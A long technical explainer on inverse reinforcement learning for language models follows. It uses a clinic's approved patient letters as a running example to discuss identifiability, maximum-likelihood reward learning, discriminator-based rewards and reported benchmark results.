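Twenty letters is also a very small sample. If one of the five personal letters had been short instead, the ratios against the drafts would be 0.90, 1.17 and 1.00, and detailed letters would rank first. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies how errors in the estimated behaviour carry over into the estimated reward. The resulting reward errors are largest for rare outputs. If a letter's true share is 1% and the engineer estimates 2%, its estimated utility is off by 0.69b, while a one-point error on a 40% share changes it by only about 0.02b.

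### What more letters would not settle

In economics, identification is the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from others that would produce the same observations. Rawat calls it the defining challenge of econometrics. Even with a million letters and the right reference distribution, the engineer could not identify everything about the doctors' utility.

The utility's scale is one thing the exemplars leave undetermined. The formula determines only r/b, so the same archive fits careful doctors who think the letters differ slightly and careless doctors who think they differ a lot. Skalse and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the analyst already knows b. For a single group of stakeholders the ambiguity often matters little, because an engineer who trains a policy on the utility also has to choose the penalty β, and only the ratio b/β affects the result. In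 the example with the drafts as reference, setting β equal to b reproduces the exemplars' shares of 40% short, 35% detailed and 25% personal letters. With β at half of b, the shares are 31%, 39% and 30%, and with β at a tenth of b they are 2%, 42% and 56%. The engineer can try several values and show the doctors the results. But if someone adds up the utilities of several groups, a group whose b is set too high gets too much weight in the total.

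Not knowing the constant c(x) is a more serious gap, because without it the engineer can't tell whether any of the letters are good. Suppose the doctors had approved 12% of the cholesterol drafts rather than 60%. The approval rates by type would be 9.6%, 14% and 15%, and the archive would look the same. For the same reason, the engineer can't tell whether the best cholesterol letter is better than the best biopsy letter.

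Exemplars also leave undetermined how a letter's total score is divided among its parts. Sun and van der Schaar describe text generation as a series of decisions, where the state is the text so far and each action appends a token. One evaluator might give a letter 1 point for its greeting, 2 for the explanation and 3 for the next step, while another gives 4, 0 and 2, for the same total of 6. Researchers call this kind of change potential shaping. It adds a bonus when the text reaches a certain point and subtracts it later, whatever the continuation, so it never affects which letter is better. A bonus for the prompt itself leaves only a constant for each prompt, which is c(x) again. Skalse and colleagues prove that potential shaping is among the changes that even unlimited data from a Boltzmann expert cannot rule out. An engineer therefore can't use approvals of whole letters alone to find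 out which sentence made a letter good.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that more varied behaviour can remove much of this freedom. If we observe an expert whose reward stays the same in sufficiently different environments, or while discounting the future at two different rates, we can recover the reward up to a constant. The nearest equivalent at the clinic would be an option that is always available, such as asking the patient to come in instead of writing. Suppose this option is worth about the same to the doctors for every record. We could then use how often they choose it to set a common zero for all the records.

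Exemplars also reveal only the average value of a choice's possible outcomes. Suppose the doctors like letters that ask the patient to ring the clinic, nine in ten callers get through, and such a letter is worth 0.8 on average. A call that gets through might be worth 1 and a failed call −1, or both might be worth 0.8. The approved letters are consistent with either possibility. If the phone line deteriorates until half the calls fail, the letter is worth 0 under the first possibility and still 0.8 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that a reward that fits perfectly in one environment can be almost arbitrary in another where actions have different consequences. Their proof requires the reward to depend on the outcome as well as the action, as it does in this example.

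The exemplars also don't determine the utility of letters that appear neither among them nor in samples from the reference distribution. The density ratio for such a letter would be zero divided by zero. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in a fixed environment, a change to the reward leaves the expert's behaviour the same exactly when it combines potential shaping with changes to events that the expert never produces. In theory a Boltzmann doctor would eventually write every possible letter, but in 300 letters she writes almost none of them. Any score for a new kind of letter therefore depends on how the evaluator generalises. An evaluator that has learned to score long, polite letters highly may do the same for one with the wrong diagnosis, if neither set contained such a letter.

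A letter that appears only in the reference sample has an estimated density ratio of zero, so its log ratio is minus infinity, even though the doctors may just not have approved such a letter yet.

### Separating values from mistakes

So far the engineer has assumed that mistakes are random and that serious ones are rarer. But people also make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose a starting model includes the date of the next appointment in 90% of its drafts, but only 80% of the approved letters have it, because busy doctors forget. If the engineer uses the model's drafts as the reference, letters without a date have a density ratio of 2 and letters with one have a ratio of 0.89. The evaluator will then score letters without a date 0.81b higher than letters with one.

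Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we can't solve this by looking for the simplest explanation of the doctors' behaviour as a whole, including their mistakes. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They assume an observer who has perfect knowledge of what the person does in every situation and of how the environment responds, and who must split the behaviour into a planner and a reward.

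Without further assumptions, any reward fits the observed behaviour, because we can always define a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward. Drawing on an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever an observer who makes no such assumptions does, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the worst possible loss.

The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Every pair that fits must produce the behaviour, and a very short program can apply the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this limit:

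- The person wants nothing, and her planner just produces what she does.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and always fails.

Each of the absurd pairs needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. A realistic account is probably much longer, because it must specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for goods, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A search for the simplest explanation would therefore tend to favour the absurd pairs.

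This last step is a conjecture, and a critic could dispute it by arguing that many biases may follow from one compact principle, such as making the best use of limited thinking time. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this idea but think that it would be extremely hard to carry out and that it assumes human goals are roughly those of evolution. Another part of their argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing the signs of both the true planner and the true reward gives a new pair, which describes a person who wants the opposite of what she really wants and pursues it in exactly the wrong way. This pair predicts the same behaviour and is almost exactly as simple, so even if the truth were very simple, we could not use simplicity to tell it from its opposite.

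Another objection is that program length, the measure of simplicity, depends on the programming language, so somebody could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this, and restrict their claim to languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. This restriction seems fair, because nobody could design the special language without already knowing the true explanation.

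People work out what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour. The Boltzmann model is one example. At the clinic, another might be that doctors don't want patients to miss appointments, or that letters written on quiet days reflect the doctors' values better than letters written on busy ones. With the second assumption, the engineer can check whether dates are missing mostly from letters written on busy days. The engineer can also ask the doctors, who will probably say that they forgot, but believing them requires a normative assumption too.

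The argument is strong on what behaviour alone can prove, but few engineers will worry that the doctors secretly want to confuse their patients. The practical danger is ordinary mistakes, such as a forgotten date. The assumptions needed to correct these mistakes are often uncontroversial, but somebody has to notice the mistakes first, and they can't be detected from a density ratio.

### When the evaluator only ranks drafts for one patient

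Skalse and colleagues suggest judging an ambiguity by its effect on the intended use. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. Suppose the clinic's policy writes ten drafts for each patient, and the evaluator only has to pick the best.

Multiplying all ten scores by a positive number or adding the same amount to each leaves their order unchanged, so the scale and the constant don't matter here. The noise can even vary from record to record. How the evaluator divides the credit within a letter doesn't matter either, as long as the totals are right.

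The Boltzmann formula itself also matters less. If the doctors chose from known drafts, density ratios rank the letters correctly whenever better drafts are more likely to be approved. The exact shape of that relationship affects only the gaps in utility between letters. An engineer who distrusts the model's account of human error can therefore still trust the ranking, as long as the errors are not systematic.

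The wrong reference distribution can reverse the order, as it did with the cholesterol letters, and a forgotten appointment date can put the worse letter first. Drafts unlike anything in the exemplars or the reference sample may rank anywhere. The more drafts the policy writes, the more likely it is that one of them is strange and scores high by accident.

Other uses need more than a ranking. If the clinic wants to send a letter automatically whenever its score passes a threshold, the unknown constants matter, because a score of 0.2 may indicate an excellent letter for one record and a poor one for another. If it wants to compare two policies by their average scores on the same patients, the constants cancel, but the noise has to be equally large for every kind of record. Suppose doctors read biopsy letters closely and skim cholesterol letters. An evaluator that uses one b for both will understate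 how much the quality of cholesterol letters matters to doctors, relative to the quality of biopsy letters. It will therefore overrate a policy that writes better biopsy letters and worse cholesterol letters.

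## Learning a utility by making the exemplars likely

The clinic's engineer could begin without any utility at all and simply train a model to write letters like the 300 approved ones. This is supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to use exemplars. Its loss is

−average of log π(y|x) over the exemplars

The probability of a letter is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the loss is a sum with one term per token. If the model gives three successive tokens of an approved letter probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, they add 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11 to that letter's loss. Training raises each token's probability, given the tokens the doctor wrote before it.

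In their 2026 tutorial, Zeng and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to minimising KL(doctors ‖ policy), which averages over the doctors' letters instead of the policy's. The loss is therefore large if the doctors often write a kind of letter that the policy almost never produces. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the policy would reproduce the doctors' habits exactly, including how often they forget the appointment date.

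Fine-tuning gives the clinic a policy, but Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) note in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* that it recovers no explicit objective that an engineer could inspect, use to choose between drafts or optimise further. The clinic might want to do all three, especially if it later switches language models. The engineer could score drafts with the fine-tuned model's own log π(y|x), but every extra token lowers that score, so it favours short letters.

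Another complaint about fine-tuning is that errors can build up in long texts. In training, the model only continues text that doctors wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. After it writes an odd sentence, no exemplar covers its situation, and it may write another. Some older analyses gave error bounds that grow with the square of the text's length. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) cite these bounds in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* as a reason to look for a better method.

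But Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that this growth is not inherent to next-token training, and that the observed errors may come from the architecture, the data or the optimisation. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) adds that errors can still build up when no available model matches the expert exactly, and that efficient algorithms can reduce this only so far. The argument from length is therefore weaker than it once seemed, and the clinic has a better reason to learn a reward, which is that it needs an evaluator.

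### From margins to maximum likelihood

Margin-based methods of inverse reinforcement learning build on Ng and Russell's suggestion to choose the reward under which the observed behaviour outscores the alternatives by as much as possible. According to *Learning from Failures* (2025), these methods require the expert's behaviour to score higher than every alternative by at least a set margin. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes them as highly effective when one reward is clearly better than the others. Approved letters rarely make one reward so clearly better. If the doctors approve both a short letter and a detailed one for similar results, no reward can score each a full point above the other.

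In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues proposed a rule that tolerates this kind of variety. Describe each letter by a few features, such as its length and whether it includes a date. Many policies would produce letters whose features have the same averages as the exemplars'. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning chooses the most random of these policies, so that it assumes as little as possible beyond the averages. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the resulting formula, which for letters is

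P(y) = exp(w · φ(y)) / Z

Here φ(y) lists the letter's features, w lists their weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Boltzmann model again, with a weighted sum of features as the reward. The engineer chooses the weights that maximise the likelihood of the exemplars. The gradient for each weight is the feature's average among the exemplars minus its average under the current model. Suppose the only feature is whether a letter has a date, and that half of all possible letters have one, compared with 80% of the exemplars. With a weight of zero, the model includes a date half the time, so the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the weight rises. It stops rising at ln 4, about 1.39, where the model also includes a date 80% of the time.

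In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) instead looked for the reward whose best policy makes the expert's behaviour most probable. They proved that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, this gives the same solution as the maximum-entropy method. Their method also works when the reward is a neural network, so nobody has to list the features of a good letter in advance. The guarantee is weaker in that case, because a point where the gradient vanishes may be only a local optimum, whereas with a weighted sum it is always a best solution.

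The 2022 paper also reduced the computation needed. Earlier algorithms fully solved for the best policy after every change to the reward, while the new one alternates between one update to the policy and one to the reward.

### A reward whose best policy would write the exemplars

Zeng and colleagues adapted this method to language models in 2025. They write rθ for a reward network with adjustable parameters θ, and they choose θ by solving one problem inside another:

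- Outer problem: choose θ to maximise the average of log π\*θ(y|x) over the expert's outputs.
- Inner problem: π\*θ is the policy that maximises the average of rθ(x, y), minus KL(policy ‖ reference).

The inner problem is the last stage of RLHF with β = 1, and the reference is usually the fine-tuned model. In effect, the engineer trains a policy on each candidate reward and keeps the reward whose policy gives the approved letters the highest probability.

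Making the exemplars likely avoids the reward that gives every letter ten out of ten. A policy trained on that reward gains nothing by departing from the reference policy, so it makes the approved letters no more likely than the reference policy does. A reward that shifts probability towards the approved letters scores higher on this objective.

The inner problem has the exact solution π\*θ(y|x) = ref(y|x) · exp(rθ(x, y)) / Zθ(x), so the logarithm splits into three terms:

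log π\*θ(y|x) = log ref(y|x) + rθ(x, y) − log Zθ(x)

Zθ(x) is the sum of ref(y|x) · exp(rθ(x, y)) over all possible letters. Its logarithm equals the highest value the inner problem can reach, which is the best policy's average reward minus its divergence from the reference. Nobody knows the doctors' full distribution of letters, so Zeng and colleagues replace the average over it with an average over the n exemplars. This gives their surrogate objective:

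L̂(θ) = exemplars' average of [rθ(x, y) + log ref(y|x)] − best policy's average of rθ(x, y) + KL(best policy ‖ reference)

To improve θ, the engineer needs the gradient of L̂, written ∇L̂, which is the direction in which it rises fastest. The term log ref(y|x) doesn't depend on θ, so the exemplars contribute only their average of ∇rθ. The rest of the formula is −log Zθ(x), averaged over prompts. Differentiating log Zθ(x) gives

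∇ log Zθ(x) = Σ [ref(y|x) · exp(rθ(x, y)) / Zθ(x)] · ∇rθ(x, y)

The expression in square brackets is π\*θ(y|x), so the sum is the average of ∇rθ over letters that the best policy writes. Putting the two parts together,

∇L̂(θ) = average of ∇rθ on the exemplars − average of ∇rθ on the policy's outputs

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient reduces to the difference in feature averages from the maximum-entropy method. In the cholesterol example, suppose all rewards start at zero, so the policy produces the three types of letter in the same shares as the drafts. The gradient is 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 for short letters, and +0.05 for both detailed and personal ones. Training therefore lowers the reward for short letters and raises the other two. Training stops when the policy's shares match the exemplars', and the gaps between the rewards then equal those from the density ratios.

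With a fully flexible reward, though, the method would lead to the same policy as fine-tuning. Every policy is optimal for some reward, such as the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities to the reference policy's, so requiring the policy to be optimal doesn't exclude any policy. Any advantage over fine-tuning has to come from how the networks generalise and how the engineer trains them. Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons why RLHF does better than fine-tuning, and both could apply here. A reward model may generalise well to new text, and the policy learns from its own outputs.

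Solving the inner problem in full for every θ would be too slow, so the engineer alternates approximate steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on the exemplars. The result is the reference, and both the policy and the reward network start from it.
2. Sample outputs from the policy for the exemplars' prompts.
3. Adjust the reward network so that it scores the exemplars above these outputs.
4. Train the policy on the new reward with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and the KL penalty.
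5. Go back to step 2 and repeat.

In step 3, Zeng and colleagues use the reward-model loss from RLHF, −log sigmoid(r(exemplar) − r(output)), with the exemplar as the winner, instead of following the gradient exactly. They explain in their 2026 tutorial that the plain difference in scores has no upper limit, so a network could keep increasing it just by inflating its scores. The logistic loss limits this because pairs in which the exemplar already scores much higher have little influence. A pair's weight in the gradient is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.007 when the exemplar scores 5 points higher.

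The substitution also changes what the reward measures. If step 3 ran to completion with a very flexible network, the reward would measure how the exemplars differ from the current policy rather than from the reference. Once the policy matched the exemplars, the reward would give every draft the same score and couldn't rank them. Zeng and colleagues go through the data only once per round, so this may not happen in practice, but the last round's reward isn't necessarily the best evaluator.

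### What the sampling bound covers

A finite set of exemplars gives only an estimate of L(θ), the average log-likelihood over everything the expert might write. Zeng and colleagues bound the error by assuming that every reward lies between 0 and Cr and that log ref(y|x) lies between Cp and 0. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|L(θ) − L̂(θ)| ≤ (Cr − Cp) · sqrt(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

A 200-token letter has a log-probability of about −200 if each token has a probability of about 0.37. With Cp = −200, Cr = 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 12.8 for 500 exemplars and 2.9 for 10,000. For the clinic's 300 letters it is 16.5, which is more than the whole range of the reward.

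Most of this comes from Cp, and it overstates the problem. The term log ref(y|x) is the same for every θ, so it can't affect which reward the engineer prefers. For the reward term alone, the same calculation gives about 0.6 for 500 exemplars and 0.14 for 10,000.

A more serious limitation is that the proof works only for a reward fixed in advance. The log Zθ(x) terms cancel because L and L̂ average over the same distribution of prompts. This leaves the difference between two averages of rθ(x, y) + log ref(y|x), one over everything the expert might write and one over the n exemplars. Zeng and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded numbers is likely to be from its expected value. But after training, θ depends on the exemplars, so their scores are no longer independent.

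The bound can then fail badly, as an extreme case shows. Suppose a large network memorises 10,000 exemplars, giving each 10 points and every other letter 0. The surrogate is almost 10 higher than with a reward of zero everywhere, because the memorised letters are so improbable under the reference that log Zθ(x) barely changes. The likelihood of new letters by the same doctors doesn't improve, so the error is about 10, although the bound for a fixed reward was 2.9.

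To hold after training, a bound would have to cover every reward the network might have learned. Even if the engineer chose from only a million fixed rewards, a standard correction would raise the bound for 500 exemplars from 12.8 to 27.8, and a neural network can represent far more than a million. The 2026 tutorial cites earlier work for the claim that the best solutions of the original and surrogate problems approach each other as the number of exemplars grows, but this bound doesn't prove it.

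A simpler solution is to keep some letters out of training. If the clinic fits the reward to 200 letters and sets aside 100, the bound applies to the average on those 100, because θ doesn't depend on them. A high likelihood on the held-out letters would show that the reward captures how the doctors usually write, including what they tend to forget.

### Results on summaries and dialogue

Zeng and colleagues first tested the method on TL;DR, a summarisation dataset of Reddit posts. A 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia language model wrote 10,000 summaries as exemplars, and a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model learned from them. The larger model had been trained with RLHF on human preferences, so people's comparisons had already shaped the exemplars.

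The learned reward became more accurate over successive rounds at predicting human preferences it had not been trained on. A GPT-4 model also compared the small model's summaries with the larger model's. The small model won 24% of the time after fine-tuning alone and 33% after the full method. A perfect imitation would win about half the time.

The second test used UltraChat, a collection of AI-generated dialogues, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already fine-tuned on it. Zeng and colleagues measured the rewards on RewardBench, a public test in which an evaluator must give the better of two answers the higher score, so guessing would get 50%. One baseline was SPIN, which also learns from exemplars and the model's own outputs. The last row, from the 2026 tutorial, shows a reward trained on GPT-4-labelled comparisons for about 64,000 prompts.

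| Evaluator | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 37.3% | 50.1% | 62.2% | 74.1% | 55.9% |
| SPIN, round 1 | 31.0% | 55.7% | 61.7% | 26.8% | 43.8% |
| SPIN, round 2 | 22.4% | 52.1% | 52.0% | 29.1% | 38.9% |
| Learned reward, round 1 | 83.4% | 58.6% | 50.2% | 81.7% | 68.5% |
| Learned reward, round 2 | 79.6% | 62.7% | 48.9% | 87.9% | 69.8% |
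| Reward from comparisons | 95.1% | 56.6% | 63.7% | 69.2% | 71.2% |

The average rose from 55.9% to 69.8%, but the fine-tuned model is a weak baseline. Its score is log π(y|x), which favours short answers. This may be why it does worse than guessing on ordinary chat. The reward trained on comparisons is a better baseline, and the reward trained on exemplars came within 1.4 points of it on average. When Zeng and colleagues trained a reward on both exemplars and comparisons for the tutorial, it reached 72.6%.

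On safety, the learned reward did no better than guessing and worse than the fine-tuned model it started from, which the average does not show. This may be because the dialogues contain few cases where the right answer is to refuse. If so, the clinic would probably have a similar problem, because its reward would be trained mostly on routine letters and might be unreliable for letters about frightening diagnoses.

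The policies improved too. On MT-Bench, where a language model marks answers out of 10, the average score rose from 5.37 to 6.33 after one round and 6.60 after two. SPIN reached 6.16 after one round and then fell to 3.29. Its second round evidently went wrong in this setup, so it is fairer to compare the first-round scores, which differ only slightly. On six standard benchmarks, the new method raised the average from 60.0% to 62.8%, although the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly.

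### Rewards inside fine-tuned models, and smaller sets of exemplars

Later work has made fine-tuning and reward learning look less different. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that fine-tuning is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a kind of inverse reinforcement learning that represents the reward and the policy with a single function. A fine-tuned model therefore already contains a reward for each token, up to potential shaping. To extract a usable version, Li and colleagues save a copy of the model halfway through fine-tuning and score each token by

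log π(token) under the final model − log π(token) under the halfway copy

The subtraction counteracts the preference for short texts. In one example, the researchers changed the multiplier in a correct overtime pay calculation from 1.2 to 2.2, and the wrong digit received a low score. They then trained four models further on this reward, using the same 100,000 exemplars, and the results consistently beat fine-tuning alone.

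Zeng and colleagues warned in 2022 that inverse Q-learning can give inaccurate rewards that don't transfer to environments where actions have different consequences. This worry seems less serious for text, because adding a token to a letter always has the same immediate effect. If the method works for letters, the clinic could get a rough evaluator from two saved copies of its fine-tuned model.

*rePIRL* (2026) extends the likelihood approach to reasoning. It learns a reward for each step of a solution, not just for the finished answer. Finding the best policy for every candidate reward is intractable for language models, so the method samples from an imperfect policy and reweights the samples to correct for the difference.

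Wiliński and colleagues compared two methods, fine-tuning and using a learned reward, at two numbers of exemplars, one close to the clinic's 300. GPT-5.1 wrote the exemplars, which were answers for adults or for children. The reward was a simple function of eight features of an answer. Another language model compared each trained policy with the 3-billion-parameter model it started from. The table shows how often the trained policy won, excluding ties.

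| Training | 500 exemplars | 4,000 exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 57.9% | 79.0% |
| Learned reward only | 64.6% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then learned reward | 65.5% | 85.8% |

With 4,000 exemplars, fine-tuning did better than the reward alone, and using both worked best. With 500, the reward alone did almost as well as the combination. Some of the reward's benefit didn't come from the exemplars, because two of its eight features were another language model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. Without fine-tuning, a policy trained on the unweighted average of those two ratings won 72.4% of the time, about as often as one trained on the reward learned from 4,000 exemplars. After fine-tuning on the 4,000 exemplars, training on the average lowered the win rate from 79.0% to 73.8%, whereas training on the learned reward raised it to 85.8%. This suggests that learning each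 feature's weight from the exemplars matters most when the policy has already been fine-tuned.

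## Learning a utility by telling exemplars from the model's own outputs

The likelihood method raises the reward of approved letters and lowers the reward of letters the policy writes. An engineer can get the same contrast more directly by training a discriminator, a classifier that estimates how likely a letter is to be an exemplar rather than one of the policy's own outputs. The training needs no scores or rejected letters, because the policy can write as many letters for comparison as the engineer wants.

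### From a classifier to a utility

Write D for the probability, according to the discriminator, that a letter is an exemplar. Training minimises

−average of log D over the exemplars − average of log(1 − D) over the policy's outputs

Take a letter with probability p among the exemplars and q under the policy. It adds −p · log D − q · log(1 − D) to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives p/D = q/(1 − D), so the best possible discriminator has

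D = p / (p + q)

The odds D/(1 − D) equal p/q, the density ratio with the policy as the reference distribution. The log-odds are therefore the utility from the earlier formula with b = 1, up to a constant for each record. A neural network can estimate these odds even for a letter that was not in its training data.

The table applies this to the 20 cholesterol letters, with a policy that writes the three types in the same proportions as the drafts. The last three rows show rewards that researchers have derived from D.

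| | Short | Detailed | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of exemplars, p | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Share of policy's outputs, q | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.444 | 0.538 | 0.556 |
| Log-odds | −0.22 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| log D | −0.81 | −0.62 | −0.59 |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

All of these rank the three types in the same order, so the engineer can use any of them to pick the best of ten drafts, but the choice matters in training. With a KL penalty of β = 1 and the original policy as the reference, training on the log-odds reproduces the exemplars' shares, while training on log D gives 45%, 33% and 22%, about halfway between the original policy's shares and the exemplars'.

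The difference arises because log D levels off as the density ratio grows. If a letter's density ratio rises from 10 to 100, its log-odds rise by 2.3 but its log D rises by less than 0.1. A fall from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers both by more than 2. A reward of log D therefore penalises letters that look unlike the exemplars and gives little extra credit for looking very much like them.

### Frozen and refitted discriminators

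The engineer can train the discriminator once and freeze it, or keep retraining it on the policy's latest letters. With a small β, the two choices lead to quite different policies.

With β = 0.1, training on the frozen log-odds again gives 2% short, 42% detailed and 56% personal letters. If the engineer refits the discriminator as the policy changes, personal letters lose their advantage as soon as the policy writes too many of them, and the policy settles at about 41% short, 35% detailed and 25% personal, close to the exemplars. Refitting therefore trains the policy to match the doctors' mix of letters, rather than to maximise their relative approval as training on the frozen log-odds does. The mix is the better target if different patients need different letters. If it mostly reflects which drafts the doctors happened to receive, the frozen reward is closer to their utility.

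Refitting also leaves the engineer without a usable evaluator, as it can in the likelihood method. Once the policy matches the exemplars, D is 0.5 everywhere and can't rank outputs. An engineer who wants to score drafts later should keep an earlier copy of D, although that copy will have been trained only on an earlier policy's faults.

The two models must also change in small steps. Suppose the policy reached 2%, 42% and 56% before the engineer refitted the discriminator. Short letters would be about 25 times as common among the exemplars as among the policy's outputs, and a policy trained fully on the new log-odds would write almost only short letters. The next refit would push it away from them again.

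### From imitating actions to recognising success

The idea of training two models against each other comes from generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon adapted it to imitation in 2016 as generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL's discriminator judges each action in the situation where it was taken, and the reward for that action is −log(1 − D). Applied to text, this would give every token its own reward. Because −log(1 − D) is always positive, the model could collect more reward just by making a letter longer. Using log D instead, which is always negative, would encourage the model to stop early. Giving one reward to the whole letter avoids both problems.

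GAIL needs a record of what the expert did at each step, but the method in *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) needs only examples of success, such as pictures of an open door. This version of example-based control trains a classifier whose odds estimate the probability that the task will be solved in the future, giving less weight to later success.

The classifier learns partly from its own predictions, which is why it is called recursive. It should output 1 for the success examples. For any other step, its target odds are its own odds at the next step times a discount factor slightly below 1. If the odds at the next step are 0.5 and the factor is 0.9, the target is 0.45, which corresponds to a classifier output of 0.31. Repeated updates carry information about success back from the final state to the steps that lead there. A similar classifier could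 score a half-written letter by how likely it is to end up as one the doctors would approve. In robot experiments, the method learned to pick up a hammer and knock in a nail, and none of the comparison methods did.

Eysenbach and colleagues also lack a reference distribution, because nobody recorded how often the person was in each state. Someone who tidies a room might put most things on a shelf at eye level, while the robot's own data come mostly from the shelf near the floor. The robot would then rate high shelves as more satisfactory. The usual assumption is that the person visited each state as often as it occurs in the robot's data. The paper also offers the more cautious option of choosing the policy that does best under the worst possible assumption about the person's habits.

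### How the choice of negatives changes the reward

A clinic's engineer makes a similar assumption when choosing which letters to label 0. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, show how much depends on this choice. Their exemplars came from GPT-4, and the models they wanted to improve were much smaller. They worried that a discriminator would learn to detect GPT-4's usual verbs and formatting, because these are enough to tell the two sources apart. Doctors' letters have similar identifying features, such as the legal paragraph at the end.

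They compared three ways of training the discriminator. The table describes them for the clinic.

| Labelled 1 | Labelled 0 | What the discriminator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Approved letters | Starting model's letters | What the doctors value, and anything else that marks their letters |
| Approved letters | Fine-tuned model's letters | Whatever fine-tuning failed to copy, which may be mostly giveaways |
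| Fine-tuned model's letters | Starting model's letters | What fine-tuning changed |

In the third version, both sets of answers come from nearly the same model, so authorship does little to help the discriminators tell them apart. This version worked best when the researchers used the discriminators to choose among several answers from the fine-tuned model. GPT-4 then compared the chosen answers with those picked by a reward model trained on human comparisons. The discriminators' choices won 42% of the time and lost 23% on harmlessness prompts, and won 32% and lost 38% on helpfulness prompts. This is a good result for a reward learned without comparisons, though GPT-4 was judging how well the answers imitated its own.

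The third version's positive examples are the model's imitations of the exemplars, so if fine-tuning on 300 letters never taught the model to put reassurance before the numbers, the reward can't favour that order. In theory, this version doesn't need a classifier. The ideal log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of a letter's probability under the fine-tuned model to its probability under the starting model, and the engineer can compute both probabilities. This is close to the reward that Li and colleagues extracted from two saved copies of a model, so any advantage of the classifier must come from how it generalises.

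### When good drafts count as bad

Some of the letters labelled 0 may be as good as anything in the archive, whichever model supplies them. Machine-learning researchers call this a positive-unlabelled problem, because the exemplars are known to be positive and the rest have no reliable label.

With unlimited data, training the discriminator to reject drafts as good as the exemplars would do limited harm. Suppose a share α of the policy's drafts is indistinguishable from the exemplars and the rest are letters no doctor would approve. The ideal discriminator gives a good letter D = 1/(1 + α) and a bad one 0. A good letter gets 0.83 when α = 0.2 and 0.53 when α = 0.9. Good letters still rank above bad ones, but the discriminator looks much less confident about them when α is high.

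The problem is more serious with 300 exemplars. A large network can push good drafts towards 0 and equally good exemplars towards 1 only by memorising the exemplars or finding some trivial difference between the two sets. As the policy improves, more of the training goes into separating letters of equal quality.

One remedy is to estimate α and correct the loss. The drafts are a mixture, so the average penalty on the bad ones alone is

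(average over all drafts − α · average over exemplars) / (1 − α)

where each average is of −log(1 − D). The engineer can use this, weighted by 1 − α, in place of the ordinary penalty on drafts. Eysenbach and colleagues cite several earlier methods that learn rewards through positive-unlabelled classification. The correction assumes that good drafts look like the exemplars, and nobody knows α in advance. The doctors could estimate it by reading 30 random drafts and saying which they would sign, which would also give the engineer some true negatives.

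### A discriminator with eight features

Another way to keep a discriminator from using giveaways is to limit what it can see. The eight-feature reward that Wiliński and colleagues learned from exemplars is a discriminator of this kind, and their method is called PARED. It describes each answer by:

- two scores from another language model, for helpfulness and harmlessness;
- the proportions of five topics, which an algorithm finds from the words in the answers;
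- the answer's length in tokens.

The discriminator is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and the products of each pair, 44 terms in all. The method uses one discriminator for adult users and another for children, but a single policy that takes the audience as an input. The reward is log D.

An engineer can read the weights and see what the reward favours. But once the averages of the 44 terms match, the discriminator has nothing left to learn, however much the answers differ in other ways. If none of the features measures warmth, the reward can't directly reflect how much the doctors care about it.

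The researchers first tested how well the discriminators recognised exemplars, measured by AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen exemplar scores higher than a randomly chosen policy output. On held-out prompts, the AUC was 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children. Guessing would give 0.5.

These figures suggest a strong evaluator, but it did much less well at picking the best of several drafts. GPT-OSS-20B wrote sixteen answers to each of 400 prompts per audience, and a Gemini model compared the highest-scoring answer with one of the other fifteen, chosen at random. Excluding ties, the highest-scoring answer won 54.1% of the time for adults and 62.7% for children. The 95% interval for adults is 48.8% to 59.3%, so the true benefit for them could be zero.

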